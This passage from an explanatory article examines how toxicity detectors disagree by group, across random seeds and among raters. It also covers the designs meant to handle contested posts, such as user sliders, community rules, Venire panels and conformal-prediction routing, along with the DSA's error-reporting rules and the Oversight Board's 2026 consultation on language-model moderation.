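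The detectors' scores differed even more on sentences that praised a group. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.957 and GPT-4o averaged 0.000. For positive sentences containing racial slurs against Black people, Claude scored between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes discuss Mistral's near-maximum scores for praise of Ku Klux Klan members under the heading of false positives. Many readers would call that praise toxic and the scores correct, so the error rate depends on who is judging.

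Template sentences are cruder than real posts, and the exact figures are out of date because newer models have replaced several of those tested. But a buyer can still use the method before signing a contract, by running the same few hundred sentences through each candidate detector and changing only the group mentioned.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two detectors can score the same on the same labels and still disagree about individual posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 40 versions of a small open language model on one toxicity dataset, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training texts and the starting values in the model's last layer. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model of the same kind and compared their decisions on four datasets.

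At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the texts. This figure depends on how many versions one trains, since each new version adds another chance of disagreement. The average disagreement between two versions, 8.3%, is more useful to a site because it estimates the share of decisions that would change if the supplier retrained the model. With a second model and different training data, at least two of 16 versions disagreed on 23.9% of texts, and the average disagreement between two versions was 6.9%.

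Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. That overstates the randomness, because on a typical contested text only about 14% of the versions, roughly five of 35, disagreed with the rest. The datasets were also deliberately hard, and the published model was right on only 58% to 68% of texts in three of the four. Versions of a better detector would probably disagree less on ordinary comments. A site could get more stable decisions by training several versions and taking their majority vote.

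The versions disagreed more about attacks on some groups than on others. With the first model, they conflicted on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% of those attacking women or men. With the second, they conflicted on racist texts more than twice as often as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Protection from anti-LGBTQ texts with the first model, and from racist texts with the second, is therefore more likely to depend on a random number.

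The models disagreed more about texts that had also divided human raters, although no model had been given the raters' split. But the models also disagreed about some texts on which every rater agreed. Disagreement between models is therefore an unreliable sign that readers will disagree, which is a problem for Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label.

Gomez and colleagues argue that these random differences violate freedom of expression, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires any restriction on speech to have a basis in law and be necessary. They concede that the treaty directly binds only states, not companies. Human moderators are also inconsistent, and may well be more so than models. But on a site with ten moderators, each moderator's quirks affect only some users' posts, whereas a single model applies the same arbitrary decision to every similar post.

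### Letting users or communities set the standard

One response is to let each user set the filter. In the 100-comment example, Systems A and B could be one detector with two thresholds, and letting each reader choose between them would suit everyone. This works only because the same four readers always dissent.

Readers differ in strictness, and the work on jury learning showed that adjusting an ordinary detector's scores for each rater makes it much more accurate for individuals. This is good evidence for offering users a slider, but weaker evidence that they would set it well, because researchers fitted the adjustment to ratings that most users will never supply. A slider also can't help someone who ranks comments in a different order from the detector. For example, a reader who minds slurs but not swearing needs a separate control for each.

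Another response is to let each community write its own rules. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of Reddit, where volunteer moderators govern each forum. Moderators usually develop the rules over time, often after somebody goes too far. A detector can learn these local standards from records of which comments moderators removed, as one research tool did.

Local rules reduce disagreement but don't end it. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study of large discussion forums and 13% in another. Moderators' labels differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% to 28% of cases. A detector trained on removal records would learn from those inconsistent decisions. Disputes over rules have also split some communities in two, giving each side a forum it can accept.

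A community can also use its members' disagreements when choosing a detector. Koshy and colleagues describe a tool by Kuo and colleagues that lets members label a test set for software they might adopt. The tool prioritizes the examples they disagree about for extra ratings. A small forum could do the same with a spreadsheet.

### Sending contested posts to a panel

The third response is to automate the easy decisions and have people make the contested ones. Most moderation teams leave each post to one person, so the outcome depends on who happens to be on duty. Asking several moderators about every post would be fairer but would take too much time. Venire, which Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit, tries to reserve panels for the posts that need them:

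1. A model learns from the forum's records how each moderator tends to decide.
2. When a new case arrives, it predicts each moderator's decision and recommends a panel if they are likely to disagree.
3. In one version of the design, the case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. They can't see earlier votes before casting their own.
4. The majority decides.

On a large public set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to panels produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which crowd workers applied a real rule from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. The second figure is probably the better guide for a forum, which will have its own rules and limited records. With panels of three, sending a third of cases requires an average of about 1.7 decisions per post and sending 60%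 requires 2.2, compared with one if no cases go to panels and three if all do.

How much a panel helps depends on how the team is split. The table applies to moderators drawn at random from a large team.

| Share of the team that would remove the post | Two single moderators decide alike | Two panels of three decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 54% |
| 80% | 68% | 81% |
| 95% | 91% | 99% |

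A panel protects users from a moderator whose view is unusual on the team. When the team itself is almost evenly divided, the decision of a three-person panel depends on who is chosen nearly as much as a single moderator's does, and the moderators would do better to discuss the case and clarify the rule. Panels can help them find such cases. In a trial, moderators from other forums found Venire's recommendations useful for deciding when to ask colleagues. But a panel can represent only the views on the team. If all the moderators misread a dialect in the same way, Venire will predict agreement and send the post to one of them.

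### Routing by conformal prediction

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, send a comment to a person for either of two reasons: the detector is unsure, or human raters would probably disagree. One network predicts both the comment's label and the amount of disagreement. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to any model's output, then turns each prediction into a set or a range. For the label, it works like this:

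1. Set aside *n* labelled comments that the model hasn't learned from.
2. For each one, measure how badly the model did, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call its value *q*.
4. For a new comment, keep every label for which 1 minus the predicted probability is at most *q*.

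With 99 comments and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.6, so that the method keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.4. If the model gives a comment a 0.95 chance of being toxic, the method keeps only "toxic" and the site can act automatically. If the model gives a 0.55 chance, the method keeps both labels and a moderator decides. Over many comments, the labels it keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

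For disagreement, the method produces a range instead of a set of labels, and moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. Keeping disagreement separate from detector unreliability is sensible because equally accurate models conflict on some texts that raters find clear, and a person should check those texts too. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that training one network for both tasks gave better performance and uncertainty estimates than training separate networks.

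The guarantee holds only on average across comments, so a detector could meet the 90% target overall while missing it badly for one dialect. It also holds only if new comments resemble the ones set aside, which stops being true as slang changes. Finally, the "correct" label is whichever one the developer used. If the developer used majority labels, a set that contains only "toxic" counts as correct for the lava comment, although four of its ten raters disagreed.

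### What the Digital Services Act counts as an error

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online services to report on their moderation at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must state the tools' precise purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by each official EU language. This breakdown is useful because Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

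Article 15 doesn't specify whose judgment determines whether a decision is an error. A platform using System A could therefore report an error rate of 0% measured against the majority label, 8% against the average reader's labels or 20% against the four dissenters' labels.

A platform enforces its own terms of service, so the natural standard for a detector is how the platform's reviewers interpret them. But reviewers make mistakes. Suppose two of them disagree on 13% of posts, as the moderators did in one of the Reddit studies, because each independently gets 7% wrong. A detector that applied the terms perfectly would appear to have a 7% error rate when checked against one reviewer. A detector's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers disagree.

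Successful appeals are easier to count than wrongful removals, but they are a misleading measure of them. If a detector removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and only 20 of the affected users appeal and win, the platform can report that 2% of removals were wrong when the actual figure is 10%. Appeals against removals also can't reveal abuse that the detector left up.

### The Oversight Board's 2026 consultation

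In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded within days in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that these models still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. They asked for regular audits and independent oversight, and for Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones.

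On 1 October, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board invited public comments for a report to the whole industry. It asked about six subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how to route cases and escalate them to people
- how to use context without introducing bias or invented facts
- how well models handle neglected languages, images, audio and video
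- what to tell users, including about appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The last of these comes closest to the problem of subjectivity, but the call doesn't address whose judgments an audit should treat as correct. The first also depends on whose judgments are used, because a model can do better than human reviewers when scored against one group's labels and worse against another's. The Oversight Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, so it is better placed than most to find out whether that happens.

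CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted examples of abuse that detectors miss. One is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Other posts carry labels such as "comedy" to appear harmless. According to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*, the submission also describes comments that make sense only alongside the post they answer, such as praise for "the half moustache guy" under a report about murdered embassy workers.

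These examples fit the view that disagreement is often error. Someone who doesn't recognise the code misses the message, and CyberWell reasonably wants systems that draw on people who do. An organisation with one cause will stress what detectors miss, while people whose jokes or reclaimed slurs keep getting removed would stress wrongful removals. An audit needs examples of both, with a separate error rate for each.

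### What a detector's report should state

- The version of the model and the date of the test. Perspective's retraining halved the number of prompts it called toxic in one benchmark.
- The definition or policy that the labels follow, and the kinds of text they cover. Perspective's F1 never exceeded 0.33 when researchers used it to measure political incivility.
- Who labelled the test set, how many people judged each text, how often they disagreed and how the developer merged their labels. System A's error rate was 0%, 8% or 20% depending on the readers.
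- What a score means, which threshold the developer used and how common toxic texts were in the test. A score of 0.9 can mean a 90% chance of toxicity in a balanced dataset and 8% on a quiet site.
- Results for each language and for abuse of different groups. OpenAI's service scored the same insults 0.417 for one group and 0.814 for another.
- How many decisions change when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed. For one model it was about one in 12.
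- What share of posts the system would send to people, measured on posts from the site that will use it. Venire needed panels for a third of cases on one dataset and 60% on another.
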